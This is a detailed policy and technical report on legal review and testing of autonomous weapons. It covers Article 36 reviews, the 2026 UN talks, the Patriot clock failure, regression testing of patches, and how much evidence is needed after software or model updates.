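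More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty also binds non-parties as customary law. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines this question for weapons that use AI. The United States reviews its weapons anyway. Its Department of Defense told researchers that its policy requires an authorised attorney to review each intended purchase, but does not prescribe one procedure for all reviews.

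Being a party does not guarantee that a state reviews its weapons. Published counts usually put the number of states known to review weapons systematically at about 20 or fewer. Ukraine's delegate told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that some parties have no review procedure, while some non-parties have effective ones.

Governments rarely publish the results of their legal reviews of weapons, and Article 36 doesn't require them to. They have real reasons for secrecy, since a review may describe a weapon's weaknesses, contain a manufacturer's secrets or count as confidential legal advice. But outsiders can't learn what test evidence a reviewer accepted, or whether an autonomous weapon has ever failed a review. Two countries that buy the same drone may also rely on the same poor test without knowing it.

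### A review step by step

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Procedures vary between countries, but a review of the tank-hunting drone would have to answer roughly these questions:

| Question for the reviewer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty or custom ban this kind of weapon? | Mostly the design, such as what the warhead contains |
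| Would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Data on the injuries the warhead causes |
| Can the army direct it at a military target and limit its effects? | Tests of recognition, navigation under jamming and blast radius |
| Can the army follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions when using it as planned? | Error rates in the expected terrain, the number of civilians there, and tests of whether the attack can be stopped |
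| What conditions should the approval carry? | Separate results for each setting, showing where performance falls |

The third and fourth questions are fairly easy to answer for a rifle. Its bullets go roughly where the soldier points it, so the reviewer can approve it and leave the choice of targets to training and orders. A reviewer who treated the drone the same way might correctly find that an army could use it lawfully in an empty desert, and approve it for that reason. But nobody would have checked whether the drone could tell tanks from tractors in the farmland where the army plans to use it.

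The conditions on an approval are therefore especially important. The reviewer could limit approval to the settings covered in the tests, such as open farmland in daylight, and exclude areas with caged tractors if none were included in the tests.

Lawyers usually need help to interpret such results. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2013) calls for lawyers and engineers to work together on reviews. Developers would learn the relevant law, and lawyers would learn how forces will use the weapon. An engineer could warn the lawyer, for example, that a 99% accuracy score came from pictures of one field in July. The lawyer could point out that a drone must not attack a tank whose crew is surrendering, which the engineer may not have thought to test.

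The review should also start early. A lawyer who first sees the drone after the factory has built 5,000 will be under pressure to approve it. If the lawyer is involved during development, testers can add the case of the surrendering crew to their plans while engineers can still change the software.

### Proposals for adapting reviews

The ICRC's guide advises reviewers to examine a weapon's accuracy and reliability, and to reject or restrict the weapon if they can't establish that its use would be lawful. In later papers, the ICRC concentrates on whether users can anticipate and limit an autonomous weapon's effects. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and a requirement that target selection be adequately predictable and reliable. By this standard, thousands of flights over one sunny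 field would not be enough evidence to justify using a drone elsewhere. The ICRC doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

In studies from 2015 and 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared how governments carry out reviews and recommended that states start them early, involve technical experts and share their methods. Sharing test methods could especially help smaller countries, which often buy weapons from abroad and may not have a suitable test range. Under this approach, the evidence is sufficient when experts have tested the weapon for its intended uses and the reviewer understands its limits. This is a good process, but two careful reviewers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same drone.

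Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and colleagues propose reviewing a weapon's individual functions as well as the weapon as a whole. Reviewers identify the tasks that the machine takes over from people and that the law of war regulates. For the drone, following a route is mainly an engineering matter, while recognising a tank, deciding to attack it and breaking off the attack are subject to legal rules. Evidence is sufficient if it shows that each regulated function meets a legal standard in the conditions where the army will use the weapon. If the drone recognised tanks well but often failed to break off attacks, the reviewer could approve it for reconnaissance but not for attacks.

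This proposal is the most useful of the three for testers because it turns a general question about lawfulness into specific things to measure. But reviewers would still need tests of the whole weapon, as they would with task-based certification. The approach also works better for recognising a tank than for judging proportionality, where testers often have no agreed answer to measure against.

### Britain, Australia and China

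British military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre. Since November 2024 the ministry has also had a policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, that covers all AI, from office software to weapons. It requires teams to assess ethical risks, test and document each system throughout its life, and refer riskier projects to more senior people.

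The American and British rules leave different gaps. The American policy exempts semi-autonomous drones from its senior reviews, but in Britain the AI in those drones falls under JSP 936. But the ministry wrote JSP 936 for all military AI, so it doesn't require senior reviews like the American ones. Neither policy sets a maximum failure rate.

At the United Nations in September 2026, Britain's delegate proposed that states use simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish how a weapon will perform, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is reasonable for a ship's gun with decades of live firings, but less so for a drone that searches among civilians, because testers can't lawfully stage the most dangerous situations with real people.

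Australia has published more about its process than most countries. Its papers for the United Nations talks in 2018 and 2019 describe its Article 36 reviews and a wider "system of control" with nine stages. These include design, testing and legal review, training, limits for each mission, and an evaluation after the weapon's use. Several stages can catch mistakes that one would miss, and the final evaluation can show whether the tests were realistic. But the stages are not fully independent. If a test overstates how well a drone recognises tanks, the people who write the training course and set the mission limits may rely on the same wrong figure.

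China is a party to Additional Protocol I but has published little about how it reviews weapons. Its 2022 regulations on testing military equipment set out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service, much like the American one. China does not appear to have published criteria for what an autonomous weapon has to achieve at each stage. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that Chinese defence experts worry about poor military data and whether AI systems can be trusted, so China's testing problems are probably similar to those in the United States.

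In the United Nations talks, China has proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, it killed indiscriminately, and it could learn and develop beyond human expectations. The ban would not cover a drone with a working off switch, even if it often mistook tractors for tanks. China would still expect acceptable weapons to be reliable and to comply with the law of war, but each government would judge that for itself.

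### Testing in the United Nations text

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

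The report's working description of lethal autonomous weapons, which is not a binding definition, covers combinations of weapons and other components that can select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that a system is still covered if it chooses for itself within a class of targets. He distinguished this from attacking a specific group that the attackers have picked. The US directive makes a similar distinction.

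The description could widen the scope of legal reviews. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final wording covers components "operating together". A distant radar or a program that assigns targets might then need an Article 36 review if it can feed information to an autonomous weapon. This would help close the gap that CSIS identified in tests of individual drones. It would also create a lot of work, because a network's components may change from one attack to the next.

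The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has these main provisions on evidence and use:

- States should test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use.
- States should review new weapons, and review them again after modifications that significantly affect how they select and attack targets.
- Nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires.
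- States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

The fourth provision would make testing easier as well as reducing harm directly, because narrower limits leave fewer untried situations.

In the last week, delegates argued over single words in the testing provision. Australia wanted to restore "realistic" to the latest draft. A speaker from Utrecht University objected to the loss of "variable" because states could then test in a narrow range of places unlike those where they would use the weapon. She suggested "representative and anticipated" environments. Each word would require a different kind of test. A test over one field with real jamming and smoke would be realistic but not variable. Testing in ten kinds of terrain could meet the "variable" requirement and still leave out the terrain where the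 war takes place. "Representative" is the best of the three for testers because it connects the test to the intended use.

Delegates also disagreed about how predictable a weapon has to be. Singapore's delegate noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard was required. France, Australia and Singapore favoured adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which helped build agreement but left the standard as open as the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence". The Utrecht speaker argued that existing law implies predictability, because commanders can't take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. She also proposed that states keep operational logs so that investigators could reconstruct what a weapon did. Such logs would help testers too.

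The group reached consensus partly by avoiding new obligations. The December draft said only that states "should" conduct legal reviews. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for the draft to become a binding treaty. The September text uses "must" for reviews, but Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word reflects only each state's existing obligations. On that reading, a state with no duty to review weapons today would not acquire one.

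The chair also removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he did so because some delegations objected to treaty language such as "shall", while weaker wording might have diluted existing obligations. The paragraph would have clarified what should happen when a weapon fails its review, including that its maker should not sell it to a less careful buyer.

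### Whether to ban unpredictable weapons

The ICRC thinks the September elements are a good basis for negotiations but do not go far enough. It has long proposed two bans, one on weapons whose operators can't predict the outcome of using force and one on weapons that target people. The ICRC's president and the United Nations secretary-general repeated both proposals in August, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC would also allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out autonomous attacks on a bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target in the morning but full of civilians by the time a drone finds it.

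"Unpredictable" can mean at least two things. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. Taken literally, this is true of every drone that searches for its own targets, however reliable, and testing can't change that. The ICRC can't intend to ban all of these drones as unpredictable, because it would still allow some autonomous attacks on tanks.

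The other meaning is that the user can't put a useful limit on the harm. Suppose a commander expects 50 drones to pass 20 civilian vehicles each, or 1,000 in all. If testers have recorded 2,995 independent encounters in the same conditions without a mistake, the commander can reasonably expect no more than about one wrongful attack. If the drones go to a town unlike anything in the tests, the same results are compatible with any number of wrongful attacks from zero to 1,000. The drone is therefore predictable enough to use in the tested conditions but not in the town.

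This meaning is more practical, and it fits the December draft's ban on using a weapon when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited. It also puts the burden of proof on the army, since a commander with no relevant test results could not claim to have anticipated the effects. Someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Predictability alone is also not enough, since a drone could predictably attack every tractor it sees.

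The second ban depends much less on test results. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for example by attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. A test might show that a weapon recognises a raised white flag, but testing can't address the ICRC's other fear, that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

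Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's delegate as saying that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. He also thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States has argued that governments understand terms such as "human control" differently. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States would rather spell out what existing law requires and list measures that help states comply.

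These states are right that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology an army uses. The ICRC describes the draft ban on unanticipated effects as an expression of that rule. Their case is weaker when they rely on national reviews, since few states are known to conduct them systematically and hardly anyone outside government can check the results. New rules would help most if they specified what evidence a review must contain, such as tests in conditions that represent the intended use. The September text moves towards this but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

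### The November 2026 Review Conference

After the experts finished, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that their report did not reflect all their progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's Review Conference in Geneva launch those negotiations.

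ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The United Nations' disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

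Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need consensus, so they could agree on stricter rules for testing. But Russia considers other forums counterproductive, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties. If they did not join the new one, it would not bind three of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons.

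## Software patches: what must be tested again

Soldiers may need a software patch urgently, but a patch can also break something that used to work. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery at Dhahran's air base did not fire because a software fault made its radar search for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. An earlier patch had helped to cause the fault. The Army had already written a patch to fix it, but that patch did not arrive until the next day.

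### The clock error

According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and to move every few hours. In the Gulf War, the batteries stayed in one place, sometimes ran for days, and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

When Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look. It then processes echoes only from that area, the "range gate". The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, so after an hour it read 36,000, and the software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24. The number it used was too small by about one part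 in a million. After t seconds of running, the calculated time was therefore short by:

t × 2⁻²⁰, or t / 1,048,576

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of operation, the gate had shifted too far for Patriot to track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

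But a slow clock does not fully explain the failure, as the computer scientist Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by almost the same amount, the errors nearly cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel learned that an earlier patch had stopped them from cancelling. To help Patriot cope with fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the clock's count, but they did not put it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it.

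Suppose the radar detects a Scud after exactly 100 hours of operation and sends another pulse one second later. If the computer uses the old conversion for both pulses, it calculates a gap of 0.999999 seconds. If it uses the accurate conversion for the later pulse only, it calculates 1.3433 seconds and looks for the Scud hundreds of metres too far along its path. The new routine was better than the old code, but using it in only some places made the tracking much worse.

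On 11 February, two weeks before the failure at Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing that Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. American commanders had not recorded such data because they feared that the recorders might shut Patriot down. Engineers released the corrected software on 16 February, but it took ten more days to reach Dhahran because the Army had to arrange transport in wartime. On 21 February the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

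They could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data. A shift of 20% in eight hours means 50% in 20 hours, the point at which tracking fails. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the error small until the patch arrived. The battery could then have tried to intercept the Scud, though this might still not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

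Short tests would have missed this fault however often testers repeated them. In a four-hour test, the gate shifts by only about 27 metres. Under the zero-failure rule, even 299 such tests without a failure, almost 1,200 hours in total, would have supported a claim only about batteries that had been running for four hours or less. Frequent patches can also hide a fault that grows with time, because crews have to shut the system down to install them. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, shutting the system down for at least an hour or two each time.

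After the war the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems of this kind. Testers can sometimes save time by setting the clock forward, which would have revealed the tracking error within minutes. This does not work for every slow fault. A program that gradually fills its memory, for example, has to run until the memory is nearly full.

### Regression testing and change-impact analysis

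The Department of Defense manual *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) lists regression testing, or rerunning earlier tests after a change, among the basic activities for military software. Developers do this testing on their own new code, with support from operational testers, before the code moves on to system-level tests.

Rerunning every test may take weeks, so engineers usually start with a change-impact analysis. They list what the patch changes, then trace what depends on it, such as other code that uses the same routine or data. For Patriot, this would have meant searching the program for every place that converted the clock's count, which could have revealed the ones the programmers had missed. The engineers then test the affected parts. They should also run a few tests on the whole weapon, in case the analysis missed a connection.

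Such connections are easy to overlook. One part of a program may work only because another part is wrong in a consistent way, as Patriot's tracking did. Parts that exchange no data may still share a processor. If a patch lengthens a drone's image recognition from 50 to 80 milliseconds, the steering code may receive its instructions late, even though it hasn't been changed.

Regression tests repeat the original tests, so they can detect only the problems that those tests could detect. If the original tests of the tank-hunting drone didn't include a caged tractor, the repeated tests won't either.

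Some patches are also meant to change test results. Suppose developers tell the drone to ignore all vehicles with cages, to protect farmers who have fitted them. The drone will now fail any old test that requires it to attack a caged tank. Someone has to decide whether ignoring caged tanks is acceptable, and change the test if it is. Under pressure to release a patch, developers may be tempted to explain away accidental failures as intended ones.

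### The directive's rules on changes

Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational test, to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use the best methods the department has, with automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states (conditions the weapon can be in, such as searching or attacking).

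Each new or revised state needs tests that show how the weapon behaves in it. If a patch also alters the state transition matrix, a table of which states can follow which, the whole weapon "may" need another operational test. DOT&E, the independent test office, directs how the armed services apply these rules, so the rules depend heavily on an office that has lost about half its staff.

The directive does not define critical safety features. A patch could leave a drone's timer and abort command intact while making the drone worse at telling tractors from tanks. Another provision should cover such a patch, because it requires the organisation that develops a weapon to test any change against the directive's general standard of sufficient confidence.

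### A patch that adds one state

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose one has five states: Travel, Search, Track, Attack and Break off. In Track, it watches a vehicle for three seconds to confirm that the vehicle is a tank. Each state could in principle lead to any of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 possible transitions. The developers allow 12 of them and block the other eight, including the one straight from Search to Attack.

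Crews complain that the munition loses tanks behind trees and has to start searching again. The developers write a patch that adds a sixth state, Reacquire. If the tank disappears during the dive, the munition predicts where it will come out and resumes the attack on the vehicle it finds there. There are now 6 × 5 = 30 possible transitions, ten more than before. The developers allow four of the new ones, shown in bold:

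| From | To Travel | To Search | To Track | To Attack | To Break off | To Reacquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | – | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Search | yes | – | yes | no | yes | no |
| Track | no | yes | – | yes | yes | no |
| Attack | no | yes | no | – | yes | **yes** |
| Break off | yes | yes | no | no | – | no |
| Reacquire | no | **yes** | no | **yes** | **yes** | – |

Suppose the munition dives at a tank, which drives behind some trees and stops. A tractor comes out on the other side, close to the tank's predicted position. The munition goes from Attack to Reacquire and back to Attack, and hits the tractor. Before the patch, it could enter Attack only from Track, so it always confirmed a vehicle first. The patch lets it return to Attack from Reacquire without that check.

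The old regression tests might all pass. A test with a single tank behind trees would make the patch look like an improvement, because the munition would hit the tank more often. To see the problem in flight, testers would need a second vehicle in the right place. They could also find it without a flight by reading down the "To Attack" column, which has a new "yes" in the row of a state that doesn't check what the vehicle is. The developers could then change the patch so that the munition goes from Reacquire to Track instead. It would lose some tanks because it would spend three more seconds confirming its target.

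Testing each transition separately isn't always enough. A transition from Reacquire to Attack is correct when the same tank reappears and wrong when another vehicle does, so testers have to consider what happened before it. With five states there are 80 possible sequences of two transitions, and with six there are 150. Testers also have to check that the blocked transitions cannot occur.

A more basic weakness of the matrix is that developers decide how to divide the weapon's behaviour into states. If they had put the same new code inside Attack, the munition would still hit the tractor, but the matrix would not have changed. It would also stay the same if they let the munition go from Track to Attack at 80% confidence instead of 95%. The directive's rule on "revised" states could cover both patches, but only if someone recognises them as revisions.

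The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Taken literally, this is broad enough to include the time since the last restart, so a Patriot that had run for 100 hours would be in a different state from one that had just started. Nobody could test every such state, so engineers have to work out which variables matter.

### What earlier evidence is worth

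Suppose the old version of the munition completed 3,000 test flights without attacking a tractor. It would be wasteful to ignore those flights after every patch, but they tested only the old version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much an old system's record can support a claim about its replacement. The record helps only if there is reason to believe that the new system is no more likely to fail on any given use.

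Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse, and let p be the old version's failure rate, which the assessor is assumed to know exactly. Before any new tests, the failure rate that the assessor should expect on average could be as high as:

1 − c(1 − p)

If the old version failed 1 time in 1,000 and the assessor is 90% confident in the patch, this comes to 10.1%. The figure is so high because the formula uses the worst case for the remaining 10%, in which the patched weapon fails every time. Even 99% confidence gives 1.1%, more than ten times the old rate.

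New tests quickly rule out a patch that ruins the weapon completely. In another example by Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system failed no more than 1 time in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse:

| New tests without a failure | Highest expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The first ten tests lower the figure greatly, but no number of tests can bring it below 0.1%, because an assessor with only these beliefs can't rule out that both versions fail exactly 1 time in 1,000. To claim a lower rate, the assessor needs evidence that the old system probably failed much less often than that.

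Ignoring the old system's record can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the assessor can describe the old system's likely failure rates in more detail, but is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Then 100,000 tests without a failure support an expected failure rate of about 1.1 in 10,000. An ordinary calculation that ignores the old system requires only 40,394 such tests to support the same rate with 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, using the old record reduces the testing needed. The 100,000 tests then support an expected rate of about 2.6 in 100,000, for which the ordinary calculation requires about 175,000. These comparisons are rough because an expected rate is not the same as a limit that holds with 99% confidence.

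Even certainty that a patch improved a weapon does not justify treating the old version's test record as the new version's. The patch might turn a weapon that fails often into one that fails just rarely enough to pass its tests, so a clean record would be less reassuring for the new version than for the old. In one example, after 10,000 tests without a failure, the cautious calculation gives about 14 failures per 100,000 uses, while applying the old version's record directly gives only about 8.

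Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a bug fix deserves more than 50% confidence, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. A patch that adds a safety check deserves more confidence, but not certainty, because the check could conflict with something else in the design. A more reliable component also does not always make a system more reliable, because the engineers who specified the component may have misunderstood what the system needs.

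Assessors also have to specify which kind of failure they mean. The Reacquire patch makes the munition more likely to hit tanks, but also more likely to hit tractors. A patch that can only stop attacks is easier to trust not to endanger tractors, but it may cause the munition to miss more tanks. Thousands of flights without failure over single tanks would not show how often the munition attacks tractors.

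### When a patch needs new approval

Under the Department of Defense directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs both senior reviews again if it "substantially" differs from the approved version, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The difference may be in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures expected from the enemy. If officials approved the loitering munition to attack tanks on open farmland, the rules might apply like this:

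| Patch | What to test again | New senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling on the operator's screen | A short set of regression tests | No |
| Corrects a clock error | Regression tests and a long run | Probably not |
| Adds Reacquire | The new state, and probably the whole weapon | Open to dispute |
| Adds supply trucks to the list of targets | The whole weapon | Yes |

Reacquire's developers could say that the munition still attacks the same targets in the same places, and that only a few lines of code have changed. A tester could reply that it can now attack a vehicle it has never confirmed, which is a substantial change in the algorithm. The directive does not define "substantially", so whether the patch fits the approval depends largely on what the officials wrote. The patch may fit an approval for "attacks on tanks in open farmland", but not one for a munition that confirms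 every target for three seconds. Officials could avoid many disputes by listing the features that developers may not change without asking.

Small patches can also add up. Suppose developers lower the confidence required for an attack by one percentage point in each of 15 patches, from 95% to 80%. No single step looks substantial, so a developer who compares each patch only with the previous one would miss the total change. That total should count, because the directive's baseline for a modified weapon is the version that officials approved.

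A weapon can also leave its approved conditions without a patch, if someone sends it to a new place. Littlewood and colleagues note that their calculations apply equally to unchanged software in a new setting that people believe is no more demanding than the old one. Engineers wrongly made that assumption when they reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5.

A patch may also give a semi-autonomous weapon more autonomy without clearly ending its exemption from senior review. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption. Suppose a drone loses sight of a tank that an operator has marked. A patch like Reacquire would let the drone choose which vehicle to follow afterwards. The developers could still call the drone semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition refers to what a weapon is intended to do, and they intend the drone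 to attack only the marked tank.

The directive requires a legal review of the intended acquisition, procurement or modification of a weapon, and leaves the procedure to other department rules. This requirement doesn't include the word "substantially", so read literally it covers even the spelling correction, which would waste a lawyer's time. The December 2025 draft from the United Nations talks is more practical. It calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. Lawyers and engineers could agree in advance which parts of the software can have that effect. For the munition, these might include the list of targets, every transition into Attack and the ability to break off.

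### Patching quickly and testing enough

The directive requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. This is sensible, because a known fault left in a weapon can kill people. But the directive does not require a demonstration that testers can retest the weapon just as quickly. If engineers can write a patch in a day but testers need a month, commanders will often have to choose between a known fault and an untested patch.

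A third choice may be to limit how soldiers use the weapon in the meantime. Restarting Patriot every eight hours would have been such a limit. An army that discovered the problem with Reacquire could switch that feature off, or keep the munition away from places with civilian traffic. This is harder for a weapon that defends people, because restricting it may leave them exposed. Faster testing would not have helped much at Dhahran, because most of the delay came from shipping the corrected software.

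Retesting can also become faster. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert (2026), in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, propose automatic regression tests and security scans whenever a programmer submits a change. Testers would also use digital twins, detailed software models that engineers update with data from the real weapon, and could run thousands of simulated missions overnight. Where possible, a small group of users would then try the patch under controlled conditions, with a quick way to restore the old version. Independent testers would keep their authority to judge the results.

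Automatic tests are probably the most useful of these proposals, because they are easy to repeat after every change. Digital twins can help with rare situations, such as the tractor that comes out from behind the trees, but only if somebody includes those situations in the simulation. A twin also has to reproduce the weapon's flaws. A twin of Patriot could have simulated 100 hours of running in far less time, but the clock error would almost have vanished if the twin had used a modern computer's more precise arithmetic instead of Patriot's 24 bits.

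Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are still immature. Developers of a combat simulator for the F-35 fighter underestimated the work and abandoned their first design. The second version succeeded, but by the time it was ready, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The faults that testers then found were more expensive to correct than they would have been earlier. A simulator that arrives this late can still help to test patches for the aircraft, but a cheap drone may be obsolete before anyone has validated its digital twin.

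Developers can also reduce retesting by isolating parts of the code. An article in War on the Rocks recommends separate software areas aboard military platforms, where new programs can read live mission data but not change it. Engineers could try a new display or planning tool there before integrating it with the platform's other software. Developers could similarly separate the munition's code that controls attacks from the code that plans routes, and allow only a few kinds of message between them. After a patch to the route planner, testers could concentrate on the planner and those messages.

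Isolation helps less when the patch concerns target selection itself, as Reacquire does. It also can't contain every effect of a patch. A display that only reads data can still show an operator the wrong position for a friendly unit, and the operator may act on it.

Testers will face more pressure as AI writes more of the code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages developers to use AI but treats the code it produces as "unverified input". (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) AI-written code must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code, or similar ones, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that developers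 remain fully accountable for such code.

The instruction also directs operational testers to accept validated results from automated tests as evidence, if the tests are realistic enough. This could save a lot of time, but it makes the quality of the automated tests more important. If the same AI model writes both a patch and its tests, it may make the same mistake in both. For example, if its patch always treats the first vehicle to leave the trees as the tank, the model would probably not write a test in which that vehicle is a tractor. The Department of War instruction requires people to review AI-written tests as well as code, and to record which models helped to write or test the software.

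Human approval may limit how quickly patches can be released. If AI tools propose 50 safety-critical changes a day and each takes two hours to review properly, a programme needs about 13 full-time reviewers. With fewer, it has to release patches more slowly or review them less carefully. Reviewers also need to recognise which changes are safety-critical. Patriot's more accurate clock routine, for example, might well have looked like a harmless improvement.

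## Learning updates and weapons that change in service

When developers retrain a recognition model on new pictures, they change millions of numbers at once, not a few known lines of code as in a patch. Nobody can work out from those numbers which tractors the new version will mistake for tanks, so testers have to try both versions to find the differences. Some systems can also change after fielding without anyone releasing a new version, so there is no obvious time to retest them.

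### Retraining, learning in the field and stored memory

In the simplest arrangement, developers retrain a model at a base and send the new version to every machine. The US Navy updates mine-recognition models for underwater drones this way, and Lockheed Martin sent updated agents to the X-62A research aircraft. Neither is an autonomous weapon, but developers can retrain a weapon's recognition model the same way. Russia may already be gathering data for such retraining through its daylight drone attacks on Ukraine.

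A model can also learn in the field by adjusting its own parameters while in use. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems calls this dynamic learning and describes its challenges as "not yet widespread". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might include drivable soil. The guidebook's discussion gives no example of a weapon that learns this way, though a classified one could exist.

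An AI agent's behaviour can change even if its model stays fixed, because the agent can store notes from earlier work and consult them later. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders. The network supports targeting but is not a weapon. As Richard and colleagues describe it, the launch announcement does not specify whether the agents keep notes between sessions.

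### Why a better average score is not enough

Suppose testers show 1,000 pictures of tanks and tractors to an old model and its replacement. The old model gets 50 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The individual answers might look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 920 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 10 |

The new model has corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If the corrected mistakes were missed tanks and the new ones are tractors labeled as tanks, the drone has become better at finding tanks but more dangerous to farmers. Even the overall improvement is uncertain. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 on the 70 pictures where they differ would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

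Researchers call the new mistakes negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all test pictures, which is 3% here. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, testers should expect the new model to fail on 4% of the 950 pictures that the old one got right, or 38 pictures. Thirty new mistakes are therefore not a sign that anything unusual went wrong in training.

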